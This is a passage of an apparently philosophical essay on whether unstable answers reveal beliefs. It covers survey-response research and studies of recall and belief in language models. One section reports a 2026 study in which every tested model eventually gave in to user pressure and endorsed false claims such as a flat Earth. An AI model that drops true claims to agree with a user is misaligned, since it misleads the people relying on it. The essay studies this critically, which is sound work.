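Making people think about a question before answering did not make their answers steadier, although it should have if people otherwise answer from too few considerations. Among people who knew little about politics, answers were less consistent between interviews when they discussed the question first. Zaller and Feldman point out that the comparison was unfair because more of the uninterested people had declined to answer in the group that answered without discussing the question first. They also suggest that discussion may bring an unrepresentative set of considerations to mind. A defender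 of the elicitation account might want type C to include only questions that people have time to think about, but this result gives little reason to expect steadier answers to those questions.

If the model is right, Owen has stored his ten considerations but no opinion about spending. He forms one when someone asks, much as MINERVA 2 assembles an answer from many traces. The trace account then implies that he has no standing belief that the government should spend more, while the majority reading implies that he does. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that people might instead keep a running judgement, updating it as they learn more and forgetting the reasons. Ichabod's belief in q could be such a judgement. Zaller and Feldman knew of evidence that people judge politicians in this way, but of none that they judge policies in this way.

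### Reporters from Russia

In a 1948 experiment, pollsters asked half of their sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters from Russia, and 37 per cent said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. When they then asked this half about the Russian reporters, 73 per cent said yes. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment in their research on question order.

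Nobody was asked both with and without the earlier question, so nobody gave conflicting answers. But if the two halves were alike, about 37 of every 100 people would say yes without the earlier question and about 73 would say yes after it. At least 36 would therefore give different answers, and as many as 90 could. If these are the only two prompts, the universal reading implies that between 10 and 37 people in 100 believed that the reporters should be admitted, and the existential reading implies that between 73 and 100 did.

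Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that the earlier question brought different considerations to mind, presumably including fairness. The same effect could push Owen the other way. Suppose an interviewer asks him about wasteful government projects just before the question about spending, and this makes two of his four opposing considerations three times as likely to come to mind as any of the others. It is as if he had six considerations for and eight against, so his chance of saying yes falls from 6 in 10 to 6 in 14, or 43 per cent. He now usually says no, although he has not learned or forgotten anything.

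The model implies that question order should matter most to people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues that found this. Earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, but had no effect on anyone else.

*Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* offers a different explanation of order effects, supported by two survey experiments. What someone wants on one issue may depend on what happens on another. For example, a person might want the United States to admit Russian reporters only if Russia admits American ones. Without changing her opinion, she could say no when an interviewer asks only about the Russian reporters, and yes just after agreeing that Russia should admit the Americans. The question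 was incomplete, and the pollsters could have learned her opinion by asking whether each country should admit the other's reporters.

### A steady view behind unsteady answers

Other researchers blame the questions for much more of the instability. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people have stable attitudes and that vague questions conceal them. Someone whose views never change might take "getting along with Russia" to mean trade in January and arms control in June, and so give different answers. Survey researchers call this kind of variation measurement error.

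Measurement error can also explain the pattern that impressed Converse. If people's views stay fixed and they make fresh mistakes in each interview, their answers in the first interview will predict those in the third as well as their answers in the second do. So the pattern doesn't show that anybody was answering at random.

If Achen is right, averaging each person's answers to several questions on one subject should reveal their stable attitudes. Suppose half the variation in people's answers to a question comes from their stable attitudes and half from errors that differ each time. The correlation between their answers in two interviews, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, will be 0.5. If researchers average the answers to four such questions, the errors partly cancel out and cause only a quarter as much variation, so the correlation rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8. With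 ten questions it is 0.91.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions within broad areas such as moral issues and the government's role in the economy. Measured this way, people's attitudes were much more stable than their answers to single questions had suggested. People may therefore have a steady state of mind even when their answers vary, which gives some support to the view that Marta believed one thing all along and sometimes failed to say it.

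But averaging reduces random variation from any source. Suppose interviewers asked Owen ten questions about public spending, and each question brought one of his ten considerations to mind at random. On average he would favour more spending in six of his answers, and his average answer would vary much less between interviews than any single answer. The average would be stable because his mixture of reasons was, even though he had no settled opinion on any of the ten questions. An average across many questions also reveals little about particular beliefs. It could show that someone generally favours government action on the economy, but not whether she thinks the government should guarantee everyone a job.

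Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried to tell whether people's answers change because their opinions are unsteady or because the questions are faulty. Faulty questions should affect everybody's answers. The researchers compared the answers that 475 Americans gave to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the four raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. They then grouped people by whether they knew which presidential candidate was further left on each issue. The correlation between these averages was 0.88 for people who knew this on all four issues and 0.36 for people who knew it on none, although both groups had answered the same questions.

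Freeder and colleagues conclude that the opinions themselves are often unstable, and that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. They leave open whether knowing the candidates' positions makes people's opinions more stable or people with stable opinions make more effort to learn those positions. The result is strong evidence that the questions alone don't explain the instability. However, people who follow politics may also understand the questions better, in which case some of the difference in stability would be measurement error.

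*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reaches a more favourable conclusion about the public. It uses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a different statistical method, and finds stable preferences in many policy areas among both more and less politically sophisticated people. Some of the disagreement may be about how to measure sophistication. When Freeder and colleagues grouped people by their general knowledge of politics, the correlations ranged only from 0.57 to 0.67.

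### Defending the opposite answer

Months pass between the interviews in these surveys, so some people may really have changed their minds. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to reduce the gap to a few minutes. They gave 160 people in a Swedish park a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. Some rated their agreement with general moral principles on a scale from 1 to 9. Others used the same scale to rate statements about current controversies, such as the claim that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism.

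Some of the statements on the first page were on a slip of paper, lightly glued over printed statements that meant the opposite. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back. When they later turned back to the first page, their own marks were beside the reversed statements. The researchers asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

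Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. Most of those who noticed thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Some defended the new position at length. Three raters, who did not know what the participants had originally marked, judged that 53 per cent had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. Participants noticed reversals of strong answers more often, but still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when they had marked 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

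Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that anyone who missed a reversal had no real attitude, since that would mean about half of the Swedish public had no attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also do not want to attribute the missed reversals to the scale, because people's arguments for the reversed positions matched the strength of the reversed marks.

The participants' arguments are poor evidence that they had already believed the opposite view. The altered page gave them false evidence about their own opinions, and people can reasonably trust their own marks on a questionnaire. Type C excludes such misleading prompts. The lack of surprise among so many participants is more telling. Someone who firmly believes that the government should not read people's e-mail ought to hesitate when she hears herself say that it should. For a dispositionalist, the absence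 of any such reaction counts against her having had the belief.

A trace theorist could reply that the original opinion was still in memory and that the marks on the page gave people no reason to look for it. Misled witnesses similarly report a screwdriver but still choose the hammer over a wrench. Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end of each session, so we do not know which view people would have given if asked again a week later.

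### What a questionnaire measures

Someone's answers to a survey may also differ from what she would say elsewhere. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll found that 37 per cent of Black Americans approved of President Reagan. Shortly afterwards a *Washington Post* poll found 23 per cent. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told people that the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. Some people may have concealed their opinions in one poll or the other. Zaller and Feldman think it equally possible that the introduction brought different considerations to mind, in which case both sets of answers were sincere. People also use surveys to cheer for their party or to annoy researchers they think are biased, and such answers lack the sincerity that the elicitation account requires.

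Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, argues that how well a questionnaire measures belief depends on which theory of belief is right. For an intellectualist, sincere assent is all or nearly all there is to believing something, so asking people is an excellent method. A pragmatist, in Schwitzgebel's sense, thinks that someone who fully believes something must also live accordingly. For example, many parents would say that their children's happiness matters more than good marks at school. If those parents are cheerful when the marks are good and cold when the marks are bad, a pragmatist will doubt that they fully believe what they said, even if they answered sincerely.

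Representationalists can attribute some wrong or inconsistent answers to failures of retrieval, while dispositionalists think any answer shows only part of the pattern of dispositions. Schwitzgebel favours a pragmatist form of dispositionalism, on which people may not know what they believe about the things that matter most in their lives. We can't determine how often people lack this knowledge from the panels and the choice-blindness experiment, because they recorded what people said and almost nothing of what they did.

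They are also weaker evidence about factual beliefs than about attitudes. Marta's neighbour had a particular name, so if she sometimes says "Hanrahan" she is making a mistake. Owen's considerations about public spending may all be good ones, and he can change his answer without having been wrong either time. He may also never have weighed them against each other before the interviewer asked him to, whereas Marta used her neighbour's name for years. We should therefore expect his answers to be less steady than hers, and we can't use the rate at which people change their minds about Russia or public spending to estimate how often they would contradict themselves about a surname.

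Schwitzgebel's remarks on child development suggest that when polls conflict, there may be no single correct figure. Psychologists disagree about the age at which children come to know, for example, that people can have false beliefs. Some reject the harder tests as too demanding, and others reject the easier ones as too generous. But if a child gains the relevant dispositions gradually, equally good tests should give different ages. Similarly, two equally fair questions about Russian reporters could produce 37 and 73 per cent.

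## Recall experiments on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, whereas survey interviewers can ask a person only a few times. They have used this repeated questioning to look for facts that a model has stored but often fails to produce, much as Tulving and Pearlstone looked for words that pupils had stored but could not recall.

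### Where a language model keeps information

A language model is a program that takes in a text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. To write an answer, the program chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can choose the most likely token every time, or it can choose at random according to the calculated probabilities. Choosing at random can produce different answers to the same question.

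The calculation draws on the model's parameters and its context. The parameters are numbers, usually billions of them, that training gradually adjusts until the model's predictions fit a vast collection of texts. They stay fixed once training ends. The context is the text the model is processing, including the question and whatever the model has written so far.

Neither source is a list of stored sentences. Training on a sentence about Paris slightly changes many parameters, and training on other sentences changes the same ones again. A model may repeat a famous passage word for word, but nobody could point to where it is written. This resembles the view that many experiences help set the same connections in human memory. The context does contain sentences, but they include questions, jokes and the user's mistakes, and nothing marks which of them are true. At each token, the model turns the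 text so far into long rows of numbers, called hidden states, and makes its prediction from those rather than by looking sentences up.

Researchers therefore have to use a model's answers or hidden states to infer whether it has stored a fact.

### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, published in February 2026, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably use for training. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. Each model faced ten tasks about each fact:

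- Two tasks supply the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model continues the passage. In the other, it answers a question about who the bassist was.
- Four tasks are questions without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which ask for the band. Each comes once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language.
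- Four tasks are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

Every model did every task eight times, and another model marked the answers. If *c* is the number of correct answers to question *q* and *i* the number of incorrect ones, the grade for the question is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

Answers that are too vague to mark do not count. Let *E* be the two tasks with the passage and *Q* the four questions without it. The definitions are then:

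- The model encodes the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*.
- The model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*.

The first definition follows the existential reading of the elicitation schema and the second the universal reading, with a majority rule for the eight answers to each question.

Take an invented fact, that Edith Lomas designed the Tarrow lighthouse, and suppose that a model gives these answers:

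| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Answer a question after the passage | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Direct question, Wikipedia's wording | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Direct question, everyday wording | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Reverse question, Wikipedia's wording | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

The model encodes the fact, because one of the first two grades is above 0.5. It doesn't know the fact, because it fails both reverse questions, the last one narrowly, with a grade of 0.50 when it needed more than 0.5. Yet 18 of its 31 marked answers to the four questions without the passage are correct, so pooling them would suggest that it usually gets this fact right.

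Calderon and colleagues also repeated the questions while letting the models write out their reasoning before answering. If all four grades for the lighthouse then rose above 0.5, the fact would count as one the model can recall only with reasoning, and otherwise as a recall failure. The models never reasoned in the tasks that measure encoding, because reasoning might have let them work out an answer they had not stored.

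The table gives the results as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
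| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 24 to 34 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them. With reasoning, they recalled half to two thirds of these. The Gemma models differ mainly in size, from one billion to 27 billion parameters. The larger ones encoded far more facts, but they also had more encoded facts that they could not recall without reasoning. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than any in the table.

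Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6 per cent of those from the most visited.

Some of these gaps come from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the passage, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six tasks, and the results are independent. It then has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.1²) of meeting the test for encoding and a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of meeting the test for knowledge. It would seem to have stored far more than it can recall, although the passage made no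 difference. The definitions also exaggerate the difficulty of rare facts. If the chance of passing each task fell from 96 to 88 per cent, the share encoded would fall by about one percentage point and the share known by 25. Results for one fact are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

A passage might also help a model work out the answer instead of retrieving it. The passages average 116 words, and a list of a band's other members, its city and its year narrows down who the bassist could be. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess. Their smallest model encoded only 14 per cent of them, so evidently not every model can work out the answers from the passages. But a large model is better at guessing than a small one. A stronger check would use passages about events after a model's training ended, since any correct answers would then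 have to be guesses.

### Asking in reverse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked what B is, a failure they named the "reversal curse". For example, a model that can identify a band's founder may be unable to identify the band when given the founder's name. Similarly, Jack could say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H.

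Without reasoning, GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and reverse questions about 74 per cent. The difference between the two definitions does not affect this comparison, because a fact counted towards either figure only if the model succeeded with two wordings. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models.

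Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. But the multiple-choice results could also occur if the models had stored the link in only one direction. Someone with a telephone number, four possible names and an ordinary telephone book can find the owner by looking up each name. Likewise, a model that has stored only the link from the band to Paterson could go through the bands on the list, checking which one leads to him. The results do show that the models fail open reverse questions even though they have stored enough information to pick the right band from a list.

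Rewording mattered much less than direction. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success between Wikipedia's wording and everyday wording. Those tests compared totals, which would be the same if each wording succeeded with ten facts on which the other failed.

### What reasoning adds

Surprisingly, reasoning helps with questions like these even though there is nothing to calculate. It may do so by making a model's answers more varied, so that some are right. A model that was wrong in all eight attempts at a question might then be right in two. This may be what happened with the Gemma models, which were less consistently correct when told to reason step by step. But greater variety cannot explain why GPT-5 and the Gemini models, whose training prepared them to reason, became more consistently correct.

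The remaining possibilities are that reasoning helps these models retrieve a fact they have encoded or that it helps them infer the fact from others. Reasoning enabled the models to produce 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests retrieval but is not conclusive, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

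Their own example shows how hard it is to separate recalling an answer from inferring it. Asked where the band Oasis played its first concert, a model might write that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at a club called the Boardwalk, and then correctly answer "the Boardwalk". Those statements could have helped it recall the answer or served as premises for a good guess, and the written reasoning would be the same either way. Nadia, who did a sum, and her classmate, who had memorised the answer, were equally hard to tell apart.

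*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports experiments on how reasoning helps with such questions. Extra text helped partly by giving the model more steps of computation, regardless of its content. It also helped when the model wrote down related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach, much as people try to remember a name by thinking about where they met the person. But models that invented a related fact were more likely to give a wrong final answer. The finding about extra computation counts against the idea that models always use their written reasoning as premises, though they could still be inferring answers within their hidden states.

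Models may also fail to make the best use of reasoning when recalling something. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), researchers added "think step-by-step" to the instructions for four models that already reason before answering. This raised the scores of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The added instruction did not help the models with mathematics, where they presumably reasoned well already.

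### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave language models a hint similar to the one letter Marta needed from her friend. They put the first token of the right answer at the start of the reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 models with publicly available parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all well behind today's strongest systems. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer.

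On three sets of English questions, the hint corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 per cent of a model's errors, depending on the model, and between 40 and 50 per cent for all but the three weakest. The largest models made fewer errors than smaller ones, but the hint corrected about the same share. It also made some right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 70B got 3,058 questions wrong without the hint, which corrected 47 per cent of these errors but changed 4 per cent of the model's right answers to wrong ones.

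The hint helps only if it is the right token. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 23 percentage points. Sok and colleagues also tried the wrong token that the model rated most likely. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66 per cent without a hint, 86 per cent with the right token and 52 per cent with this wrong one. Starting the reply with a neutral phrase made almost no difference.

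These controls show that the content of the hint matters, but it would matter just as much if the models were guessing. Sok and colleagues give the example of a question about which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. Someone who has no idea may well say "Paris" on hearing that the answer begins with P. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and has stored the answers to 30 of them. If the hint brings back all 30 and allows a lucky guess on one in five of the other 70, it will correct 44 errors. A model that had stored none of the answers but could guess 44 of them from the first token would get the same result. Giving the model a wrong token cannot distinguish these two cases, because it leads the model away from the right answer in both.

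A token can also reveal more than one letter. In English, the first tokens averaged three to four characters. But even when the first token was a single character, accuracy still rose by 6 to 21 percentage points under stricter marking, depending on the model.

Sok and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that the hint often helps a model recall something it has stored. For the first, they had the models reason about each question 16 times without a hint. Llama 3.1 8B found the right answer at least once for 77 per cent of the errors that the hint corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. The hint and repeated reasoning therefore tend to succeed on the same questions, but this could also happen if some answers were easier to guess.

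The second piece of evidence is better. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They focused on questions where the model had assigned the right token a low probability and the other token about the same. If the models were only using the token as information, they should have continued equally confidently from either one. Instead, the four models tested were more confident after the right token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

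This preference is real but not strong, since it went the other way in at least a third of cases. It may also reflect partial knowledge rather than knowledge of the answer itself. When asked who composed a Russian opera, a model might continue more confidently from "Tch" than from "Wil" only because it associates Russian operas with Russian names. Matching the answer types more closely made little difference in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that such associations are not the whole explanation.

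Models could rarely find the right start for themselves. People who cannot recall a name sometimes go through the alphabet, hoping one letter will bring it back. Sok and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 36 possible first characters. The results included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the model was usually still more confident in its own wrong answer, so accuracy improved only a little.

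### Answers a model never gives

A model's hidden states may favour a right answer that the model never writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in three small and now old models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). The researchers asked the models roughly 1,700 questions about who wrote a book, who someone married, which label represents a musician or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

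They then measured knowledge by how well a method of scoring separates right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they formed every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The table shows three ways of scoring Gemma 2's answers to a question about which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

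| Answer | Correct | Chance of writing it | Chance of judging it correct when asked | Score from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

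If asked whether a suggested answer was right, the model would very probably accept both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Only the scores from the hidden states put both correct answers first.

Those scores come from a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the answer is correct. For each of the three models and four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher average *K* than any method that relied on the model's outputs. Its *K* was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best such method. The advantage was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge, if that is what the advantage reflects, varies greatly between models.

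For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent. But all 1,000 attempts used the same wording, and as Calderon and colleagues point out, a fact that seems accessible only through a model's hidden states might still come out in a different context.

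How researchers train a probe partly determines whether it detects knowledge already in the model or adds its own. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test, so it couldn't memorise the answers. A probe this simple also can't contain facts about hundreds of authors and record labels. The information that separates right answers from wrong ones must therefore be in the hidden states.

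This information need not be knowledge of the particular fact. In the Volvo example, a probe that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would get a perfect score. The probe could also have learned to tell normal names from odd ones. That would have worked fairly well in training, because the correct examples were the models' most likely answers, while the incorrect ones came from a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. However, choosing the answer the model was most likely to write worked less well than using the probe, so the probe was not just measuring how likely each answer was.

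Even if the hidden states contain the fact, the model may not use it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they do not guide anything the tree does. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers altered models' hidden states and got correct answers to questions the models had previously answered incorrectly. These studies are evidence that models can use this kind of information, but not that they use what this probe detects.

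The probe also scores an answer only after the model has processed it together with the question, so it tests recognition, as showing Marta a list of surnames would. Its success is limited. When the researchers made sure the right answer was among the candidates, the probe ranked it first for 32 per cent of the questions. The models' own most likely answers were right 21 per cent of the time.

### How far the likeness to human memory goes

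These results most closely parallel the finding that a cue works best when it matches how someone learned the material. Models recall a fact well when they see the passage they probably learned it from, and less well when a question reverses the direction in which they learned it. Thomson and Tulving chose which word their students would see beside BLACK, but Calderon and colleagues had to assume that the models had learned their facts from text like Wikipedia's. Berglund's experiments are closer to the human ones because the researchers chose the sentences the models learned from and their direction.

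The comparison with tip-of-the-tongue states is looser. Brown and McNeill's students noticed that they could not produce the word, and many felt that they were about to. The models in Sok and colleagues' study usually gave a wrong answer instead. They do show something a little like hesitation, since their probabilities are most evenly spread at the first token of an answer. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the more uncertain first token 60 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. This does not show that the model has a feeling of knowing. Both teams that studied models say they are comparing behaviour and do not claim that people and models share a mechanism.

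Trying to recall something can also change a person's memory, whereas answering a question doesn't change a model's parameters. But within a conversation, the answer becomes part of the context and can influence what the model writes next. A model that has just written "BMW" may defend that answer when someone asks about the bus again, although in a new conversation it might have written "Volvo".

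## Whether language models whose answers shift have beliefs

An encyclopedia stores facts without believing them, so a model that has stored a fact need not believe it. Beliefs guide decisions. Someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella, turns down a bet on sunshine and says "probably" when asked if it will rain. If a model's answers and decisions fit together in this way, that is a reason to credit it with beliefs, even if its answers vary somewhat between conversations.

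### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, from September 2026, tests for this kind of fit. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The first area was patients who might have chronic kidney disease, described by details such as age and body mass index. The second was unfinished games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who the werewolves are, and the third was social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

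Twelve of the decisions put the same choice in different ways. One prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. In another, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that would win four points if the patient was ill and lose one point if not. The bet is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent, so a model that chooses only by the best average result should answer all three alike. Other sets of prompts used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

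The researchers then assumed that a model has one degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that all 16 answers depend on it. In one version of their formula, the chance *P* that the model says yes when the threshold is *t* is given by

logit(*P*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)]

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), α is a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply the model's choices change at the threshold. Suppose that *z* is 0.25 and α is 0. The table shows the chance of a yes for two values of β.

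| Threshold | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 per cent | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 20 per cent | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 10 per cent | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 per cent | 0.86 | 1.00 |

When β is 10, the model nearly always does what the instructions require of someone whose degree of belief is 0.25, but when β is 1, it often doesn't. In the study, stronger models' choices changed more sharply at a threshold.

To test the formula, the researchers estimated *z* from a model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate when the researchers had fitted the formula only to other areas or other ways of presenting the choice. A single probability from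 one of the best models was enough to achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive success above chance.

If a model had one belief for estimating and another for deciding, as the witness seemed to have one for line-ups and another for sketches, two numbers should predict its answers better than one. The researchers found that using two numbers barely improved the predictions, which is evidence against that kind of fragmentation.

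Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was described differently. The researchers think such a model may still have a degree of belief but convert it badly into decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, showed almost no difference across the three descriptions of the choice.

These results are better evidence about beliefs that models form when asked than about latent beliefs. Each prompt included a description of the whole case and an instruction to reason before answering. The models had no opinion about a particular patient until a prompt described him, so they worked out their view afresh each time, as Nadia did with her sums. Some of the agreement also comes from the cases, because any competent system would give higher answers to all 16 prompts for an obviously ill patient than for a healthy one.

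### Talking a model out of the round Earth

A model that answers separate prompts consistently may still change its answer when a user argues with it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user, whether or not the user is right, "sycophancy". It probably arises in part because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

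In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed 16 models to give up five well-established claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight models were available in October 2025, and the other eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were their successors in February 2026. The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing, all without offering evidence against the claims. A model gave way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. Admitting uncertainty did not count.

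Every model changed its answer. Those from October 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to change the answers of all of them. Some of the newer models kept their answers despite these appeals and changed them only after the user had pressed philosophical doubts about whether they could know anything. This suggests that sycophancy has decreased, which fits with reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that they have worked to reduce it.

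Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having given way if it did so at any point in any of five conversations, so the study does not show how often models give way. If a model had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving way at each of 20 turns in each conversation, it would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of doing so at least once. The turns were not independent, since each built on the last, but the standard is clearly strict. It resembles the universal reading, on which a single failure is enough to deny the belief. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the conversations ended when a model gave way or continued for all 20 turns, which matters because a model that briefly wavers differs from one that stays persuaded.

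Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims were not core beliefs for these models. A core belief is one that so much else depends on that a believer keeps it even when she cannot answer an objection. Many people would keep saying that 2 + 2 = 4 even if they could not refute a sceptic. But the researchers did not put people through the same conversations or test whether models give up less important claims more easily.

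It is also unclear whether the models changed their minds or played along. At one point the user told the model to state, without caveats, that the true claim was false. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model can pretend without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described horizons and sunsets on a flat Earth, which someone might do whether they believed it or were telling a story. It would help to ask the model, later in the same conversation, to plan a real flight from Chile to Australia. If it had only been playing along, it would probably still plan a route for a round Earth.

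### Beliefs written in a file

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have beliefs even if its answers never shifted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of belief allow language agents to have beliefs. A language agent combines a language model with files and a program that decides what the model reads. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals. The program picks out the sentences that seem important and relevant and passes them to the model, which writes a plan for the resident to follow. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what they would like to do there.

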